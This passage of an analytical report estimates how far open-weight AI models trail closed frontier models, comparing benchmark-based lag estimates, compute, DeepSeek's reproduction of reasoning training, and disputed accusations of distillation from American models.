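| Assumption | Tokens | Pretraining compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 10 |
| As many as the K2-Horizon models | 22 trillion | 14 |
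| As many per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 31 |

The bottom row is less extreme than it looks. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022, but all three estimates are below Llama 3.1 405B's 38 tokens per active parameter. Matching the speculative estimate of 66 for GPT-5 would take over 100 trillion tokens. K3 is a much better model than Llama 3.1 405B, but by this estimate it did not shorten the compute lag, and its pretraining used between a fortieth and a twelfth of GPT-4.5's compute.

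Moonshot AI says changes to K3's design, data and training recipe made its "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times that of K2. If that figure is right, K3's pretraining would have taken between 24 × 10²⁴ and 78 × 10²⁴ FLOP with K2's methods.

Estimates for the other large open-weight models of 2026 are scarce. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6. Its figure for Kimi K2.5 is about twice the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain Kimi K2.

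Developers of open-weight models say they are short of chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after announcing K3 because it lacked the compute to serve customers. Serving is a separate problem from training, although the two compete for the same chips. Other companies can ease the serving shortage by hosting the model once its weights are public. Tang Jie of Z.ai, quoted in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

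Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Spending by American developers is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Epoch AI expects American export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips in China to keep the compute gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Chinese developers can partly get around these limits by renting chips abroad or smuggling them. Closed developers also face shortages. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

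### Models that run on a gaming card

Compute also limits who can run an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a room of expensive hardware to run, so for many people the relevant lag is between closed frontier models and the best open-weight model their own computer can run.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate included models of up to 40 billion parameters. A model that size fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory only in compressed form, taking up 20 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter.

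Epoch AI's data allow a check with the strict matching rule.

| Test | Best small model by August 2025 | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74%) | o1 (75%) | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B (82%) | o1 (84%) | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Qwen3 30B, July version (53) | o3-mini (55) | 6 months |
| Arena | Qwen3 30B, July version (1,382) | o1 (1,398) | 8 months |

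The close agreement among the four tests is reassuring, but they all measure short questions and chat, where open-weight models do best. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost by using smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which is far too big for a gaming graphics card, scored 82.3% on MMLU-Pro, while the closed models scored 87.4%. Models with about 14 billion parameters, a practical size for a personal computer, were 11–13% less accurate than the closed models.

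The finding still held narrowly in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out on 25 February 2026 and scores 144.9 in Epoch AI's table. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first closed model to reach that level, 11 months earlier. If Qwen 3.5 Flash had scored about two points lower, well within its margin of error, it would have been matched with o1 instead, and the lag would have been 14 months. Kimi K2.5, then the best open-weight model of any size, had a strict lag of less than six months at release.

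GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run an equally capable model in roughly 18 months, or around the start of 2028. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If the forecast and the rating are both right, a gaming card will reach that level about two years after closed models did.

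## Why the estimates differ, and whether the gap has narrowed

Published estimates of the lag for 2026 alone range from about two months to ten. The table below lists the main estimates since 2024 and the choices behind them. One source, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | Scale | Matching rule | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
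|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Separate public tests | Similar scores | Best open models up to late 2024 | About 12 months (6 to 20 by test) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Lenient | Best at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose | Similar scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Combined score from 16 benchmarks | Similar ability, and trend lines | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
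| Study of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | 9 public tests | First model past each threshold | Any open-weight model | 4 to 6 months |
| Same study | 8 private tests | First model past each threshold | Any open-weight model | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Lenient (strict) | Best on each day, January to May | 4 months (6) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Strict | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
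| Dborin, June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | Closed frontier at the same score | Best on each benchmark | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Combined score, changed tests | Similar ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | Comparable performance | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | Four agentic benchmarks | Higher score | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
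| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR's time horizons | Ratio of time horizons | Probably very few | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ECI | Similar score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Strict | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Amazon Ergo) | 3 months (6) |

The estimates in the table span two years, so some of the variation could reflect real change in the gap. But DeepSeek and CAISI tested the same model within weeks of each other and estimated lags of 2 and 8 months, so the choices listed in the middle columns must affect the estimates a lot.

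### The matching rule

Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 depends on the definition of catching up. It is four months if a near-tie counts and six if the open-weight model must score higher.

Under the strict rule, a difference of a tenth of a point on the ECI can also change the estimated lag by almost two months, as it did for Kimi K2.5.

The day of the measurement can add another month, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro between its release and 3 December.

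### The tests

The choice of tests has the largest measured effect on the estimates. It changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag by six months, and the study of 17 benchmarks found lags about four months longer on private tests than on public ones.

The scales give very different lags for the same model, Kimi K3. Moonshot promised the weights for 27 July 2026, and the table counts every lag to that date.

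| Scale | Closed models at a similar level | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's agentic benchmarks | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), which K3 beat | Probably 7 weeks or less |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Level first reached on 23 April, when GPT-5.5 came out | 95 days |
| ECI, from an early unofficial score | Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 158 to 172 days |
| Arena text ranking | Claude Opus 4.6 (on Arena since 6 February), which was still ahead | At least 171 days |

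The 95-day figure comes from Raschka. The ECI row uses a score that the blogger thezvi reported in *On Kimi K3*. In Epoch AI's May table, the closed models that first reached the scores in that range came out on 5 and 19 February.

thezvi thinks that K3's benchmark results modestly overstate its practical ability, and put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. SemiAnalysis also distrusts its own short figure. Its staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around the model and partly because developers can train for public benchmarks.

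The scales disagree partly because open-weight developers catch up much faster on some subjects than on others. Dborin found that the lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately. A scale that includes a lot of coding will therefore give a shorter lag than one that doesn't.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the areas developers compete on change every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT, they competed on chat, mathematics and simple code, and later on complex code and other tasks for agents. Closed developers are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle to keep up. Lambert acknowledges that evidence on these newer areas is very limited, and they make up little of the scales that produce the shortest lags.

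### The models compared

Comparing an open-weight model with a single well-known closed model can show no lag, as when K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena. Axios also reported that K3 outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier. thezvi criticised Axios for concluding from Arena that China had erased America's lead.

Counting only American open-weight models doubled the lag in December, from three months to six.

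The choice of closed model matters even when a study avoids these problems. Kimi K2.6's strict lag on the ECI is 153 days because Gemini 3 Pro set a record in November 2025. Lambert points out that developers hardly used Gemini 3 for agents, despite its excellent benchmark scores. If a study excluded it as unrepresentative, K2.6 would be matched to GPT-5.2 Pro and its lag would be 130 days. Excluding a record-holder because it is unpopular is hard to defend, but the example shows that a single release can change the estimated lag by about three weeks.

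### Test settings

No study estimates how many months test settings add to or subtract from the lag, but the effect could be large. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed hacking tasks with five times as many tokens raised its time horizon by as much as ten months of progress. If a tester gave the larger budget to only one of the models being compared, the resulting error would be bigger than the lag.

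Published scores can come from tests that use different numbers of tokens. Moonshot ran all its K3 tests at maximum effort, which thezvi notes typically uses many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or Sol.

Government testers avoid the problem by giving every model the same budget and the same simple scaffold. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that developers train their models to work inside richer programs, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, so a plain scaffold hides part of what the models can do. They cite Bun, a large software project that moved to another programming language in a million-line change, although they say benchmarks suggest that AI cannot yet do such work. They want testers to run each model in its preferred program with its own prompts.

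That would also raise the scores of closed models, so it is unclear whether the lag would shrink. SemiAnalysis credits part of Anthropic's advantage to Claude Code, which suggests the lag could grow.

### What counts as released

Open-weight models can usually be downloaded soon after they are announced. The planned delay was 11 days for Kimi K3 and two weeks for GLM-5.3. The choice of date can matter more for closed models, because developers sometimes hold back their best models or give them only to selected partners.

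Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations. On 16 October, GLM-5.3's strict lag on the Cyber ECI was 176 days if Mythos Preview is excluded and 192 days if it is counted as released. The difference is only 16 days because OpenAI released a strong public model soon after Mythos Preview. For an open-weight model that fully matched Mythos Preview, the difference could be about two months, because Anthropic did not release Fable 5, a public model of the same class, until 9 June.

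CAISI tested the restricted model Mythos Preview, with its system-level safeguards switched off, alongside the public models. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, which tests rewriting software, it scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a difference within the margin of error. Counting Mythos Preview as part of the frontier would therefore lengthen some estimates of the lag much more than others.

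Closed developers also finish training their models some time before outsiders can use them. SemiAnalysis puts this delay at 218 days for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4's release, but more than 23 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. For Mythos, SemiAnalysis assumes that training ended in mid-February 2026, 51 days before the restricted preview and 114 days before Fable 5.

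Adding closed developers' whole delay between training and release to the lag would overcorrect, because open-weight developers also take time to release their models. A fair comparison of what laboratories can do would add only the difference between the two delays, but open-weight developers' delays are mostly unknown. thezvi argues that fast followers such as DeepSeek ship as soon as they can. If so, their delays are short, and most of the closed developers' delay should be added.

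SemiAnalysis cites these delays to answer the objection that the lag has shrunk only because closed developers now spend more time on safety testing. GPT-4's delay was nearly twice as long as the one from Mythos to Fable, which doesn't fit that explanation, but two cases are too few to show how delays have changed in general.

Some closed systems never receive a score. Epoch AI's table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI. Lags based on public releases therefore probably understate how far open-weight developers trail the best existing systems. Where dates are known, the understatement ranges from two weeks to several months. This correction doesn't matter to a company choosing between models it can use.

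### The dispute over the trend

The main evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from Artificial Analysis scores and AISI's tests. yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Intelligence Index fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, though its long network test showed little improvement.

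Mozilla announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had "narrowed to just 3%", but this is a gap in scores and doesn't give a lag in months. Like Stanford HAI's percentages, it may also depend on where the scale's zero is.

Others think the lag is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, which Bogaart and colleagues described as a slight widening. In the study of 17 benchmarks, the lag has grown since January 2025 on both private and public tests. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's trend lines for record-setting American and Chinese models as showing a widening gap.

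None of the evidence that the gap has widened is strong. The rise in Epoch AI's average is within the margin of error. CAISI's chart depends heavily on the three tests where V4 Pro did badly, as Brand and Lambert also point out. CAISI's next estimate, on a changed set of tests, was two months shorter. Brand and Lambert note that the lag on the ECI has stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek-R1.

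The two indexes that cover the whole period disagree even under the same strict rule. Each figure in this table is the lag in days on the weights' release date.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Progress Index | ECI (May 2026 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | | 153 |
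| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 158 to 172 (unofficial) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | |

Since R1, the lag has halved on the Progress Index but grown to about five times its original length on the ECI. Most of the disagreement comes from R1's own lag, which is almost four times as long on the Progress Index as on the ECI.

The trend depends as much on the starting point as on the index. The decline in yaroslavvb's series begins with DeepSeek-V3, which had the longest lag in that series. In the study of 17 benchmarks, the rise begins around R1, when the lag was shortest. DeepSeek released these two models 25 days apart. A series usually moves back toward its average after a peak or trough, so a trend measured from either can appear even if nothing lasting has changed.

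Dborin's analysis of 18 benchmarks is better evidence about the trend because it doesn't depend on one index. For each month, Dborin found how long ago the closed frontier had been at the open frontier's level on each benchmark, then averaged the 18 lags and fitted a line to the averages. The line is almost flat, at just under five months.

The average lag can stay flat even when the lag on individual benchmarks changes a lot. On one coding benchmark, the lag fell by 13 months, which lowers the average over 18 benchmarks by about three weeks. An increase of about three weeks on each of the other 17 would cancel this. The lag has shrunk a lot on coding and has probably grown a little elsewhere, so people who look at different tests reach opposite conclusions.

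Brand and Lambert wrote their commentary together but disagree about the size of the gap. Brand believes the best open-weight models are close to closed ones in real performance. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks closed models have a larger lead.

### A forecast that came due

The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin fitted a straight line to it and extended the line, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin's title comes from this forecast, though Dborin did not believe it.

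On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. This is not an exact test because he used the Progress Index, but both indexes come from Artificial Analysis. The lag had not been near zero in November either, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind.

The forecast was fragile from the start. In yaroslavvb's data, a line from the widest gap (9.8 months in December 2024) to the latest (3.4 months in June 2026) reaches zero in late March 2027, almost four months after Dborin's date. Both lines also continue below zero, which would soon put open-weight models months ahead of closed ones, and nothing in the data supports that. Copying a known method can quickly cut a lag from ten months to three, but reaching zero means matching a closed model on the day it comes out, before anyone has had time to copy it.

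The flat line for Dborin's 18 benchmarks implies a lag of a little under five months in December. That is longer than the 93 days Raschka measured, but closer to it than an estimate of zero.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles rather than following one continuous trend. A closed developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. SemiAnalysis divides the period since 2022 into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and asks how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one.

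For each era, SemiAnalysis chose benchmarks that were difficult at the time, from school arithmetic, short programming tasks and general knowledge early on to software engineering, web research and office work most recently. It set the best score on each benchmark to 100, scaled the others to match and averaged them. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. The gap was 12.1 points when R1 came out in the second era, and it closed only with R1's May 2025 version.

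SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up has halved with each era. It also reports how often new closed models appeared. The last column gives the lag in releases, which is the time to catch up divided by the average interval between releases.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Time to catch up | Average interval between closed releases | Lag in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
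| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

The lag has fallen by about two thirds when measured in months, but it has not fallen, and may have grown, when measured in releases. This supports thezvi's remark that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models, "but the months are denser now". Releases are a poor unit because companies can split the same progress into many small updates, but the comparison shows that much of the drop in months could come from the whole industry moving faster.

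The halving is also less regular than SemiAnalysis suggests. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, so the time to match the stronger model fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The lag for the first era may be overstated. Some open-weight models beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on standard tests in late 2023, and Llama 3 70B outscored GPT-4 on two tests in April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. With only three eras, changing any one lag by a few months would break the pattern.

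The idea that the lag moves in cycles is more convincing than the claim of a halving. It fits Lambert's account of changing subjects, and it explains why the lag looks shortest late in an era, when everyone is competing on tests that closed developers have already mastered.

### The same lag at a faster pace

When closed models improve faster, a lag of the same length means a larger capability gap. The closed frontier rose by 14 points a year on the ECI from September 2024, so a four-month lag equaled a gap of a little under 5 points.

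Frontier scores have since risen faster. The best score in Epoch AI's table was 159 in April 2026. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of at least 10 points in six months, or about 20 a year. At that rate, a four-month lag equals almost 7 points. If Claude Fable 5.2's November score is included, the pace is about double the old one and the same lag equals 9 points.

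The same effect appears in hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, much more slowly than since 2024. At the 9.8-month pace, the study's open-weight lag of 5.7 months would mean that closed models could do tasks 1.5 times as long as open-weight models could, instead of twice as long.

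The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, or by about a third. If closed models were improving about 1.5 times as fast by then, the gap in ability was roughly unchanged. thezvi makes the same point, calling the two ranges "roughly a similar amount of progress gap in absolute terms".

The lag also reacts late when the frontier speeds up. In another invented example, closed and open-weight models both gain 1 point a month, with open-weight models four months behind. At month 0, closed models start gaining 2 points a month, while open-weight models continue to gain 1. The lag stays at four months until month 4, when open-weight models reach the score closed models had at month 0, and then starts to grow.

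| Month | Closed frontier | Open frontier | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 | 108 | 100 | 8 | 4 months |
| 8 | 116 | 104 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 124 | 108 | 16 | 8 months |

Over the first four months, the score gap doubles but the lag stays at four months, because open-weight models are still passing levels that closed models reached before the speed-up. The lag then starts to grow unless open-weight developers also double their pace from month 4. So if the lag stays constant while the frontier accelerates, open-weight developers have accelerated too.

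On the Progress Index, open-weight developers seem to have kept pace as the frontier sped up. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, well after the speed-up began. The ECI evidence suggests they have not kept pace. According to thezvi, K3's unofficial score in July was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's four-month average ends in May, too early to show whether they have kept pace since.

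## What the lag shows about the spread of know-how

Open-weight developers have repeatedly matched closed models within months, although closed developers rarely publish their training methods. One possible reason is that know-how leaks quickly between laboratories, but other causes would also produce a short lag, and several could contribute.

| Explanation | What the follower uses | What would lengthen the lag |
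|---|---|---|
| Methods spread | Technical details from papers, gossip or researchers who change jobs | Stricter secrecy |
| Distillation | The closed model's answers, as training data | Blocking bulk use of the model |
| Common inputs | Public research and better chips, available to both sides | Less published research, fewer chips |
| Knowing it is possible | The news that someone has succeeded | Keeping results quiet |

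If followers mostly rely on distillation, closed developers can lengthen the lag by controlling who uses their models, but such controls will change little if both sides mostly draw on the same public research.

### How DeepSeek reproduced reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a long chain of thought, and that the model's scores rose steadily with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training questions. It also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on o1's reasoning.

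DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, with its weights and a paper on how to build it. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. Give the model a question with an answer that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem.
2. Have the model write 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
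3. Score each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so step 4 gives each right answer about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good the answers are. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

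DeepSeek first applied GRPO to the base version of DeepSeek-V3 without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand cleaned-up examples and ran reinforcement learning again. It then trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the model from that stage, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

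DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company first disclosed the cost of its reasoning training in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of its paper. That training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

### What R1 did and did not match

This table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The figures for o1 and o1-preview come from OpenAI, which may have run the tests differently. DeepSeek used OpenAI's figures for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

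| Test | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | | 53.3 | 61.7 |
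| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was far ahead of o1-preview on competition mathematics and level with the full o1, which was only a month old. It was slightly behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The tie on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about reasoning, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 50.8% in DeepSeek's comparison. Guo and colleagues note that they had applied little reinforcement learning to software tasks and that R1 could not use tools such as search engines.

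R1 trailed o1 by the most on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code adds few. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.9%, and R1's extra training added only 5 points. DeepSeek had reproduced the effect of OpenAI's new training method within months, but not all of o1's other strengths.

### Why DeepSeek needed only four months

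Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. PPO dates from 2017 and research on chains of thought from 2022. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The goal was also widely shared. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

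OpenAI's announcement then confirmed that this combination worked. It also included scores for the full o1, about three months before that model's release, so rivals knew how much they could gain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Once one laboratory succeeds, others put more effort into the same approach because they know it can work.

Distillation probably mattered less for R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply collect them, and R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without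 OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek does acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, without DeepSeek intending it.

Low cost also helped DeepSeek. Cottier, who later led Epoch AI's 2024 report, concluded from the spread of GPT-3-like models that developers can slow followers down by withholding the weights when training is expensive, but otherwise have to rely more on keeping their methods secret. Reasoning training was cheap for anyone who already had a strong base model. The main runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours in total, or less than 12 days. OpenAI therefore depended mostly on secrecy, which gave it a lead of about four months.

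Even those four months may overstate how long the method took to spread. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time building and releasing a product.

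### Accusations of distillation

In the strict sense, distillation means training a smaller model on the probabilities a larger model assigns to every possible next token. Companies usually show outsiders only the final text, so the current dispute is about training on that text. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using OpenAI's outputs to train R1. Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says DeepSeek asked Claude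 to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce the kind of material that OpenAI had hidden. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The American government made broader accusations. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a memo. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, it named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot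 on 30 September of distilling its models on a wide scale.

China's commerce ministry called the advisory's claims groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Ho has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained its models on data from DeepSeek's, though he is unsure how much weight to give them.

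In the most specific dispute, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Fable 5's outputs could therefore have improved the last stages of K3's training, but hardly its pretraining. Moonshot could have used outputs from older Claude models for longer.

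The evidence that Chinese developers collected outputs from American models on a large scale is fairly strong, although Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to defend export controls it has long supported. The evidence on how much this improved the Chinese models is much weaker. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models but gives no estimate. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude is part of the explanation for K3 but "nothing close to the whole story", and points out that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. Proof that a company distilled therefore doesn't show that it helped much. thezvi also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House official who had joined OpenAI, saying that distillation cannot explain away K3's performance. OpenAI accused Moonshot two months later.

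### How much time distillation saves

By a rough count, the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, containing about 4.3 billion tokens, to train R1 and to distil it into smaller models. The table compares this total with Anthropic's counts of exchanges, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Ho takes from Nathan Lambert.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Compared with R1's dataset |
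|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | About a third |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 30 times |

The gain from distillation depends on the size of the model being trained. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. After distillation from R1, open-weight Qwen models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The smallest still scored 83.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the benefit also varies widely between subjects.

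Based on this and other evidence, which he calls patchy, Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. Distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks their developers targeted, and closed developers can withhold their best models. Distillation can't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, because a model learns a wide range of tasks largely through its own trial and error.

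Nobody has a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. One crude conversion uses Epoch AI's figure that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. On that basis, a twofold saving in compute would equal about 5 months of progress and a fivefold saving about 11. That range is wider than the current lag on most indexes. The conversion also assumes that compute is the only thing that limits followers, and that without distillation they would not find another way to save it.

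### Talent and copied methods

Researchers who change jobs can take methods with them. Ho sees little reason to think this favours the followers, because researchers move in both directions and the richest companies attract more of them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

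Closed developers can also copy from open ones, most easily when the open developers publish everything. Anyone, including closed developers, could read DeepSeek's paper on R1. One researcher told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models may have drawn on R1.

Ho adds that even a follower who understood a closed model's innovations on release day would need to train a new model, which might take three months, while the closed developers kept improving theirs. That training time sets a minimum lag for capabilities that need a new pretraining run. DeepSeek avoided most of the wait because it had just finished V3.

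### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

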